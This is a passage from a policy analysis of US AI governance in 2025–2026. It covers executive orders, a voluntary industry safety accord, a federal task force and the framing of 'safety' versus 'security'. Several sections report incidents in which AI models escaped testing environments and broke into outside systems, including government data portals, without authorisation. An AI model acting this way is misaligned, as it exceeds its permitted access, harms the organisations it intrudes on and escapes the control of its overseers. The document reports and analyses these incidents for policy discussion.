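- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither condition clearly.
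- Models under review have to be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in a review.
- The framework does not restrict open models after release.

The exclusion of open models is consistent with the Action Plan's support for them, but it is hard to justify on security grounds because developers cannot recall these models after release.

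Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Officials had told companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

Meanwhile, AI models were breaking into computers without being told to. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions by its own models. The framework had no process for publicly reporting such incidents when they involve unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. State laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident either.

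These incidents show a weakness in treating them purely as a security problem. Trump's order is mostly about hostile people: adversaries who steal technology, attackers who exploit software and criminals who use AI. At Hugging Face, the intruder was a model that its developer had failed to control. Biden's officials would have called that a safety problem. Testing such a model's hacking ability might show how much damage it could do, but not whether it was likely to act without permission.

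One industry source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the document. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unpublished on 13 October, two weeks after the White House's safety accord.

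The testing centre had also paused its reports because officials told it to do so while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Was it a reversal?

Cameron called the order a "fundamental shift" from the administration's hands-off approach. In mid-June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a government that opposed regulation but intervened in one company after another without clear rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had accused Biden of claiming too much unilateral authority over AI, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome".

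The White House presented the order as the next step in a consistent policy. Its fact sheet contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand" with industry, and lists the repeal of Biden's policies, the Action Plan and the order against state laws as earlier steps. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, also places the order within the administration's broader policy of supporting innovation.

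The fact sheet describes the Action Plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" and omits its recommendation that the government work with developers to test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. That recommendation is the best evidence that Trump's order is consistent with the plan, because the order develops part of it. Readers of the full plan would have found the order less surprising than the headlines suggested.

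Just Security makes a different argument for continuity, based on how Trump governs. It describes a "Chokepoint State", in which officials control access to something valuable and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. It argues that large AI companies accept this arrangement because they help write the rules and can become trusted partners, while smaller rivals are excluded. In Paris, Vance had warned that incumbents would use safety rules this way. The danger is at least as great when the rules are secret and the incumbents are among the few who have seen them.

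The order's text is mostly consistent with earlier policy, but officials' actions in June were not. Taking a released American model away from its users, or asking a company to hold one back, is very hard to reconcile with the January 2025 promise to remove barriers to innovation.

Some members of Congress wanted to replace the voluntary arrangement with a compulsory one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley responded to the order by promoting a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's co-sponsors included Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws.

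## September 2026: the "Super Intelligence" order and the White House safety accord

In his June 2026 order, Trump treated advanced AI mainly as a tool for hackers and did not use the word "safety". On 29 September he signed an executive order telling the federal government to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and a short accord in which the leaders of six technology companies promised to develop their most advanced models safely. The accord covers loss of control, the part of what Biden meant by "safety" that Trump's earlier orders had left out, but it has no legal force of its own.

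### A summer of incidents

More disclosures followed OpenAI's admission in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a testing environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had escaped their testing environments.

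Some of the targets belonged to governments. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

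*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this the "most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. According to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), some technology leaders suggested slowing the development of frontier models to reduce the risk of losing control. The leading companies had said very little about that danger in their submissions to the White House eighteen months earlier.

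Trump was unmoved, at least in public. Days before the accord, he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", by which he meant that the government should not add rules. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a commentary published on 25 September, described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development must accelerate without ground rules from governments. Gold thought that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, contrasted with Trump.

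### Renaming artificial intelligence

Trump had wanted a new name for AI since at least July 2025, when he complained about the word "artificial" at the launch of the Action Plan. He raised the idea again at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

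About a week after the UN speech, Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as 14434.

Trump told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in its letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. He added that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*). He exempted existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives. The instruction applies only as far as the law permits, and many statutes use "artificial intelligence", including the one that required the budget office's guidance on agencies' use of AI.

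Under the order, "Super Intelligence" for now has the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This can include a program that recommends which benefit claims to check for fraud, though nobody would normally call such a program superintelligent.

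Trump's reasons for the new name apply to far fewer systems than the definition covers. He wrote that today's "frontier systems" do much more than imitate human intelligence, and that they "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and other fields. If he is right, that supports a new name for frontier models, but it only weakly supports renaming the other systems.

According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. People who use the word this way are often warning about losing control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had called Biden's order too long when he ran Scale, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if AI systems could improve themselves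 without limits.

Officials who want to discuss that possibility now need another term for it, because the government uses their usual word as its name for all AI. Trump came close to the older meaning on 4 December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

In the order, Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence to Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. This part of the order has the most potential legal effect. Little else would change if Congress only changed the name, but a narrower or wider definition could change which systems fall under existing laws.

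Politico described the order as an attempt to "rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The timing fits that explanation, and Trump wants the public to be optimistic, which a name that suggests excellence may encourage. But he had been complaining about "artificial" for over a year, starting well before the summer's incidents, so he may simply have disliked the word.

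Some agencies were slow to adopt the new name. The government's testing centre had become CAISSI by mid-October, and the White House launched a "super intelligence" competition for children. But Giella reported on 6 December that some agencies still used "AI", although Trump had called people who did not use his term "the enemy".

### What the companies promised

Trump and the company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. The accord has one page of text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and one page of signatures. Trump posted both pages on Truth Social with little explanation, and Stanciuc's article incorrectly treats them as part of the order.

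Mascellino lists seven signatories: Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day, did not sign. No one signed for Microsoft or Amazon, two of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025.

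The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also make sure that its models do not hack or access computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
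3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It will independently assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** The people who run the controls, and both sets of auditors, will report to this committee, which has to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve.

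The promise about hacking most clearly reflects the summer's incidents. In the June order, Trump focused on what a hostile person could do with a model. Now the companies promised to stop models from breaking into systems that neither the developer nor the user had told them to attack.

The companies also promised to monitor their own models' "alignment". Here the word means following human intentions, as it did at Bletchley, whereas the Action Plan's passage on Chinese models used it in a political sense.

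The signatories wrote that every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely", agreed to work together on safety standards, and described the controls as critical to "a safe future for everyone". They did not define safety, but they repeatedly wrote about controls and technology "operating as intended". That wording covers loss of control and many accidents, but it is less suited to harm that a developer intends or does not mind, such as a chatbot that works as designed and keeps lonely users talking for hours.

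The listed dangers are close to those that Biden's officials wanted companies to test for. Discrimination is not among them, and it was not on Biden's list of tests for companies either. So by September 2026 Trump had accepted most of the safety agenda for frontier models, including the word "safety", while still rejecting the civil-rights provisions that Biden had combined with it.

On paper, the companies promised more than Biden's order had required, including an outside auditor and a board committee. But Biden's reporting requirement was binding, and the results went to the government. Under the accord, reports go to a company's own directors, and none of the four layers involves sending anything to a regulator or publishing it.

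Some of the promises, which the White House wanted to keep voluntary, also overlap with laws that states were enforcing, including California's rule on safety frameworks and Illinois's on independent audits. The White House was still asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

### How binding is "morally binding"?

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. The comparison is inexact because courts can enforce a constitution. The signatories were more modest, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that they would carry out the steps either way.

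The accord's signatories and supporters disagreed about what should come next. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and treated the matter as settled. Amodei, whom Sacks had accused of fear-mongering a year earlier, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

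Huang, sitting beside Trump, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Gina Raimondo had made nearly the same argument under Biden, as had Ursula von der Leyen in Paris. By September 2026 a company leader could make it in front of Trump without seeming to criticise him.

Critics objected that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. The companies compete fiercely, and each has a reason to spend less on safety if it thinks its rivals will do the same. A law would reduce that temptation by binding all of them, whereas the accord leaves it in place and covers only the companies that signed.

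The critics got a good example on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported, in an article Basu cites, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, another internal team would have helped very little, because executives could have ignored it too. The board committee is a better remedy, since the people who find a problem can report it to directors who do not run the company. But it works only if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive and perhaps delay a profitable product.

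Trump's officials argued that the accord had more legal force than it seemed to. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who heads the government's personnel office, and other officials believed that outside audits and reports to boards have serious implications under securities law and could rival traditional government oversight. This is plausible to an extent, because once an auditor has told the directors about a serious flaw, they can no longer say they did not know, and investors may sue if the company misled them about it.

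But securities law protects investors, and a company can often satisfy it by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits but does nothing for people harmed by a model.

Consumer protection law may offer another route. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive customers, and eight states sued OpenAI two weeks later over its claims about safety. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and then skips it might face a similar case, depending on what it told its customers. Nobody has yet tested the accord in court.

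Both the White House and the companies had reasons to prefer a voluntary accord. A Senate draft that month would have let the government block unsafe models. Trump did not want to slow the industry, and most of the companies did not want officials deciding when they could release a product. Auditing themselves was a less burdensome alternative. The promise could still be useful, but these motives help explain the quick agreement after a year of public quarrels.

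### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was "very close" to naming someone to lead AI policy. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Clayton also became the administration's "AI czar". He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knew the law Kupor's argument relied on. Curi describes Kupor as another co-chair.

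Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the task force as bringing together federal policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of 'Super Intelligence Task Force'* emphasises its aim of keeping the United States ahead in the AI race. Kupor told Axios that Trump wanted no bottleneck on innovation and wanted America to stay ahead while finding a safe way forward.

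An intelligence chief is a natural choice to help lead the response to AI companies' failures if the administration had come to see AI mainly as a security matter. The choice of the Federal Trade Commission's chairman is more surprising, because in 2025 the White House had told officials to look for commission investigations that burdened AI innovation.

Curi describes two camps within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary review of models before release. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worried that new rules would slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies. Clayton had to get the group to work together, much as he did with the intelligence agencies.

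Kupor played down the split, saying there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else because "we need to win". Neither camp seems to have disputed that goal, but they disagreed about whether oversight would help or hinder it, a question the word "dominance" had left open. Bessent could argue for oversight on the grounds that a disaster would set the industry back, while Sacks could object that a delay would hand the lead to China.

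Kupor also opposed writing detailed rules soon. He said the worst thing officials could do was build a regulatory scheme on the assumption that knowledge about AI would stand still, which would have unintended consequences. This is a reasonable objection to rules about particular techniques or thresholds, which do go out of date. It is less convincing against a law requiring the four layers, because they are worded generally and the companies can update the standards under them. Kupor did suggest the task force might end up dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies.

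The task force acted before it had formally adopted a charter. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this incident prompted the group's first "action". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the charter was in place by 15 October and that the group had 120 days for its work, which takes it into February 2027.

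It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had not required companies to report incidents. Trump's officials were now demanding these reports less than two years after he revoked Biden's reporting requirement.

But Biden had relied on a statute, whereas neither a task force's request for reports nor Trump's signature on an accord can create a legal duty. Companies still had a strong incentive to cooperate. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, and officials might do something similar to any company that ignored the task force.

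### Deadlines for auditors and boards

The accord had no dates in it until 3 December, when the task force's leaders met representatives of all six companies and agreed on deadlines for its four main goals, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported. Semafor wrote that setting deadlines "adds heft" to a "nonbinding" agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

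Each company has to form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The companies therefore have to hire auditors before finishing the standards that the auditors will presumably check them against. That may be sensible if the auditors help shape the standards. But a company can meet the first deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, and because it chooses the auditor itself, it has some freedom to pick an undemanding one. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, but they work under established accounting rules and a regulator can punish them for bad work, neither of which the accord provides for AI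 auditors.

Faisal notes that there are no penalties for missing the dates. Because there are only six companies and the deadline is public, it should be easy to find out by January which of them have hired an auditor. The auditors' findings will be much harder to learn unless the companies or the task force publish them.

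## What the seven cases share, where they differ and how the change is explained

Between January 2025 and September 2026, Trump and his officials changed which dangers of AI they described, as well as the words they used for them. In early 2025 they warned mostly about regulation and bias. By June 2026 they were warning about hackers, and in September six companies promised that their models would not break into other people's computers.

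| Case | Main value words | Threat named | Duty created, and on whom | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2025 | Dominance, leadership, innovation | Barriers to innovation; ideological bias | Agencies review and undo Biden-era measures | Binding on agencies |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Opportunity | Excessive regulation; censorship; authoritarian regimes | None | Neither |
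| Agency documents, March to June 2025 | Innovation, standards, dominance | Bureaucracy; foreign rules; cyber, biological and chemical risks | Agencies safeguard their "high-impact" AI; the testing centre evaluates models | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Innovation, dominance, security | Losing the race; regulation; malicious actors | Tasks for agencies; a proposed DNA-screening rule for institutions with federal research money | Recommendations |
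| Order of December 2025 | Dominance, leadership | State laws; adversaries in a race | Federal officials challenge state laws and look for funding to withhold | Binding on federal officials |
| Order of June 2026 | Innovation, security | Adversaries and criminals | Agencies defend networks and design tests; developers may submit models | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
| Order and accord of September 2026 | Super Intelligence, responsibility, safety | In the accord, models that hack or help make weapons | Agencies use the new name; six companies set up controls and audits | Order binding on agencies, accord voluntary |

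The binding duties fell almost entirely on government. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the failures of autonomous AI systems, describes the Action Plan as federal policy actions "rather than binding obligations on developers or deployers". The last case has the same division. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order governs federal agencies' official communications, while the technology executives signed a separate accord.

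Companies still faced pressure in other ways. Those that sell to the government have to accept its contract terms, including the rules on ideological neutrality. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

The cases differ most in the threat they describe. Trump named no foreign rival in the January 2025 order. He added "adversaries" in December 2025, when he wanted to override state laws, and gave them a much larger role in June 2026. Apart from a short research section in the Action Plan, the cases hardly mention models that act against their developers' wishes until the accord.

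### What the words add up to

The table gives word counts for three of Trump's orders, which are short enough to count by hand. The texts come from the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and, for the June 2026 order, the Federal Register again. The counts cover each complete text from title to signature and include whole words only, so "secure", "safeguarded" and "innovate" do not count. "Dominate" appears in none of the three.

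| Word | January 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Security, outside the names of offices and systems | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Innovation | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dominance | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leadership | 3 | 3 | 0 |

"Dominance" is rare in all three orders. It mattered in 2025 because Trump put it in the sentence that states the policy, and officials had to use that policy to decide which rules were obstacles. In June 2026 he moved it to a sentence about cybersecurity and made "innovation and security" the policy. The December and June orders are similar in length, so length alone does not explain why "security" appears more often in the June order.

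Headings are a better guide to a long document than whether a word appears in it, because most common policy words are likely to appear somewhere. The Action Plan's three main headings include "innovation" and "security" but neither "dominance" nor "safety".

Word counts can mislead. Two-thirds of the uses of "security" in the June order are in names such as the National Security Agency. The January order uses "safe" only once, in the title of Biden's order. Vance said "safety" five times in Paris, more often than the word appears in the three Trump orders combined, although safety was not what he had come to discuss.

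The same word can also mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, scored how closely words are associated within 15-word stretches of official AI documents from the United States, the European Union and China. A score of 0 means two words appear together about as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. "Safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34) in the American texts, and to "health" (0.52) in the European texts. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24).

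Guo and Zhang conclude that governments can agree on the importance of "safety" while regulating different things. Their American documents date from 2023 to 2025 and include Biden's order. Because the scores do not separate the two presidents, they cannot show what changed under Trump. But they suggest that "safety" in American policy already had a lot to do with whether a system works dependably. If so, the Action Plan's research on robustness kept much of the old meaning, and a count of the word "safety" would not show this.

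The White House also changed how it described its own record. In a November 2025 fact sheet on a programme to use AI in science, it credited the January order with enhancing "America's global AI dominance" and listed the July order as one against "woke AI". In a June 2026 fact sheet, it described the repeal of Biden's policies as "unleashing a new era of innovation" and the July order as a measure against "ideological biases or social agendas". The later fact sheet is less combative, but two fact sheets on different subjects are weak evidence of a trend.

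### Losing a race as a threat to survival

One explanation comes from international relations. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, treats "security" as a status that people give to an issue. Guo and Zhang summarise the idea: an issue becomes a security matter when someone successfully presents it as an existential threat that requires extraordinary measures. The theory has four main parts:

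- a speaker with enough authority for others to listen
- something whose survival the speaker says is at stake
- an audience that has to accept the claim
- measures that the audience would not normally tolerate

The threat may be perfectly real. The theory is about what a speaker gains by describing it as an emergency.

Trump and his advisers obviously had the authority, but it is less obvious what they thought might not survive. Losing a technological race to China would not by itself destroy the United States, and the Action Plan is mainly about who will set standards and gain economic and military advantages. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) gives a version that fits the theory better, in which an administration that treats technological primacy as a national security imperative can oppose anything that slows American AI as strategically dangerous, including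 safety rules that work.

In the theory's terms, the administration tried to securitize the AI race but only partly persuaded its audience. Companies repeated the language of the race, but the Senate voted 99–1 against suspending state AI laws, and Congress had not overridden those laws by late 2026.

Deregulation is also an odd emergency measure, because governments usually invoke emergencies to do more than the law normally allows, such as keeping secrets or restricting trade. In January 2025 Trump cancelled a predecessor's order, as presidents often do, and kept a campaign promise that his party had justified by complaining about lost innovation and left-wing ideas. The protection he gave up for frontier models was a reporting duty first introduced only fifteen months earlier, which weakens the objection that giving up protections against serious harm is itself extraordinary.

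Securitization explains the return of government control in June 2026 much better than it explains why Trump dropped "safety" in January 2025. The government set a classified threshold for powerful models, kept its testing framework from the public and used a private letter to restrict an American company's product, which are the kind of measures the theory predicts. However, officials were responding to the danger of hacking, and they slowed down two of the leading American developers.

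### "Safety" as a partisan word

A simpler explanation is that Trump's supporters had come to associate "safety" with things they disliked, especially content moderation and diversity policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, records the view that the term "AI safety" had been "poisoned" in Washington by the time Trump's officials were deciding what to do with the AI Safety Institute.

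If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to have avoided the word "safety" where it suggested Biden's AI policy and kept it elsewhere, and they mostly did. Trump used it in the title of an order on biological research and when he exempted child safety laws from his proposal to Congress. By the accord of September 2026, the word had lost its association with Biden's policy, and "safe" and "safely" returned in a text about weapons, hacking and control that did not mention discrimination.

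In at least one awkward exception, the White House left "safety" out of its March 2026 recommendations to Congress even in the part on protecting children, where few Republicans would have objected to the word.

Britain is a useful comparison because its government had no quarrel with Biden. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that Britain may have renamed its AI Safety Institute to match its American ally's language, and says the institute's fundamental objectives did not change. The claim about objectives needs some qualification, because the British and American institutes both turned away from social harms at about the time "safety" was removed from their names.

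Domestic politics therefore explains the choice of words and the loss of the civil-rights provisions quite well. It does not explain why Trump ended the duty to report on frontier models. The tests it covered did not address discrimination, and he could have kept the duty as a national security measure, as he later did with voluntary testing.

### What the companies wanted

Abiri attributes the change more to interests than to sincere belief. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the administration's view that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. He argues that this view survives because it suits companies that want freedom from accountability and politicians who want a simple story. He describes a process of "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country that removes its rules gives its rivals a reason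 to do the same, until all of them are less safe.

Abiri cites OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the White House as examples of the rhetoric. They are weaker evidence than they look, because both companies may have been copying the president they were writing to, who had just made dominance his policy.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, offers better evidence on timing. He studied 14 essays, blog posts and book chapters that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025, looking for "techno-supremacy", his term for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled individual sentences, for instance as promising a near-utopian future or dismissing a concern, and gave each label a weight of one or two. A text's score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against, adjusted for the text's length.

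The executives did not all agree. The investor Marc Andreessen's two texts were extreme examples of the doctrine, while a 2023 text by Anthropic's Dario Amodei leaned strongly the other way. The texts became more polarised, and on the whole more favourable to the doctrine, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Ten of the 14 texts combined visions of an almost perfect future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Writers often acknowledged a risk only to present another technology as the solution.

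The titles of two texts by Google's Sundar Pichai illustrate the change. In 2020 he explained "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI". In 2025, writing about the Paris summit, he welcomed "a golden age of innovation".

So the industry's language was already shifting before Trump returned to office, which fits the idea that he took up a vocabulary companies had prepared but does not prove it. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claim about the effects of these texts, and by leaving out speeches and social media posts he also leaves out Elon Musk. His scoring also partly assumes its conclusion, because an executive who rebuts a criticism earns points for the doctrine whether or not the rebuttal is correct.

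Industry interest does explain why the duties on developers were voluntary. Defense One called the order Trump signed in June 2026 "business-friendlier" than the earlier draft because it shortened the government's early access to models. Basu summed up the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

But "industry" is too broad a term for some of what happened. Anthropic supported California's safety law, which other companies had reason to dislike, and several developers asked Trump to keep government testing. No company is reported to have asked for export controls on its own models.

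The companies did not need the word "safety" to disappear either. They used it in their joint submission in 2025 and endorsed it in 2026. They cared more about whether a rule was binding than about what officials called it.

### Old work under new names

Some of the change was only relabelling. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the June 2026 order, notes that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded. Relabelling concerns how much changed rather than why, so it does not really compete with the other explanations. A government could rename its work to please voters or companies, or to make it sound like national defence.

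Siddiqui and colleagues make the main scholarly argument for continuity. They thought standards policy and chip controls had changed little, and that the "most notable shift thus far" was in framing, particularly the avoidance of "safety". They also cited the survival of the AI Safety Institute as an example of continuity.

The words "thus far" matter because Siddiqui and colleagues published in June 2025, the month the Commerce Department renamed the institute, and before the Action Plan and the order against state laws. They analysed 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, before Trump's return, and their remarks about his second term are a short addition to the background section. Their paper is good evidence that little besides the language had changed in the first few months of that term, but it doesn't cover the following year and a half.

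*Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes another kind of continuity. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework before Biden signed his order, so the revocation did not affect the framework's status, although Trump's officials still wanted NIST to edit it. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration also continued to issue guidance on AI in their own fields.

The relabelling account fits the work of government employees well. They tested models for hacking and weapons risks under Biden and continued to do so under Trump, and DARPA, the military research agency, took up the problem of controlling AI systems in more detail than Biden's order had. The account fits poorly with what companies and agencies owe to other people, because two of those obligations ended and did not continue under a new name. Developers no longer have a duty to report, and people who apply for benefits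 no longer have a general right to know that an agency used AI in deciding their case.

The new label had consequences even where the work stayed much the same. Once the administration treated hacking ability as a matter of national security, officials could classify the threshold for testing, which Biden had published. Secrecy may be justified, since a detailed test could help attackers, but it reduces public scrutiny.

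### Leading as a way to be secure

The administration answered the charge that it had abandoned safety by linking AI leadership to security. Trump begins the December 2025 order, as published in the Federal Register, by stating that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security. On this view, a country protects itself by being ahead, so he did not give up one goal for another.

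A good argument for this is that the company with the most capable model is the first to discover what such models can do, and it can warn others before a hostile government builds something similar. Anthropic did roughly this when it shared Claude Mythos Preview with organisations that could repair flaws in their software. If a Chinese military laboratory had reached that point first, it would probably have exploited those flaws instead. A rule that delayed American developers but not Chinese ones could have made that outcome more likely.

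The argument depends on someone using the lead for defence. A head start of a few months helps only if developers share what they find and others repair their systems in time. Both take effort that a company in a hurry may prefer to spend on its next model. Abiri adds that in the long run the race could push countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

The incidents of summer 2026 are harder for the administration to answer, because a larger lead over China would not have prevented them. The models that broke into other organisations' systems came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American companies that were supposed to keep the country secure by staying ahead. Because the United States was leading, it faced this danger early, and in some cases its own agencies were the targets.

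### Did the public accept the new words?

Trump asked the public directly about only one of his words, in his Truth Social poll on "super intelligence". But the voters were people who followed him on his own network, and he did not let them choose to keep "artificial intelligence". The result is very weak evidence of what Americans in general think, and no evidence of whether they prefer dominance to safety.

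The 2025 consultation on the Action Plan is no better as a measure of public opinion, because people chose whether to respond. Most of the individuals who responded wrote about copyright, which fits neither the old vocabulary of "safety" nor the new one of "dominance" and "innovation".

Many elected politicians, including Republicans, kept proposing AI laws after Trump told the states to stop. Politicians have a strong interest in knowing what voters want, so they probably did not expect voters to punish them for it.

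A representative survey would be more informative, provided it asked people to choose between "innovation" and "safety", because almost everyone likes both when they don't have to give up either. A fairer question is whether people would accept slower progress in exchange for stricter safety rules, and whether their answer would change if China did not slow down.

### Accidents without an adversary

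"Security" covers much of what Biden's officials meant by "safety". It is also less partisan, and the agencies responsible for it have money and experience. But security work usually begins by asking who might attack. In his June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, Trump promised to protect computer systems from "external threats" and American technology from adversaries. He headed the section on law enforcement "Protection Against Criminal Actors".

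Many accidents have no attacker. Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses. The model is designed to take a patient's weight in kilograms, but after a software update the hospital's records supply it in pounds. The model treats a 44-pound child as weighing 44 kilograms, more than twice the true weight, and recommends far too high a dose. A tired nurse accepts the suggestion because the model has always been right before.

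Nobody has hacked the hospital or stolen anything, and the model has done what its developer intended. Testing whether it can write malware or design a pathogen would not reveal the problem. To prevent the accident, someone has to check what happens when two systems exchange data, make sure staff have the time and confidence to question a suggestion, and collect reports of errors so that other hospitals can learn from them. Biden's programme to track clinical errors involving AI was an attempt to do the last of these.

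*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) explains why such cases need their own approach. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents involving software for decades. The field's central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people, organisation and rules around the machine. A reliable component can still cause harm in a badly designed system, as the dosing model does. Dobbe therefore objects to equating safety with a model's reliability.

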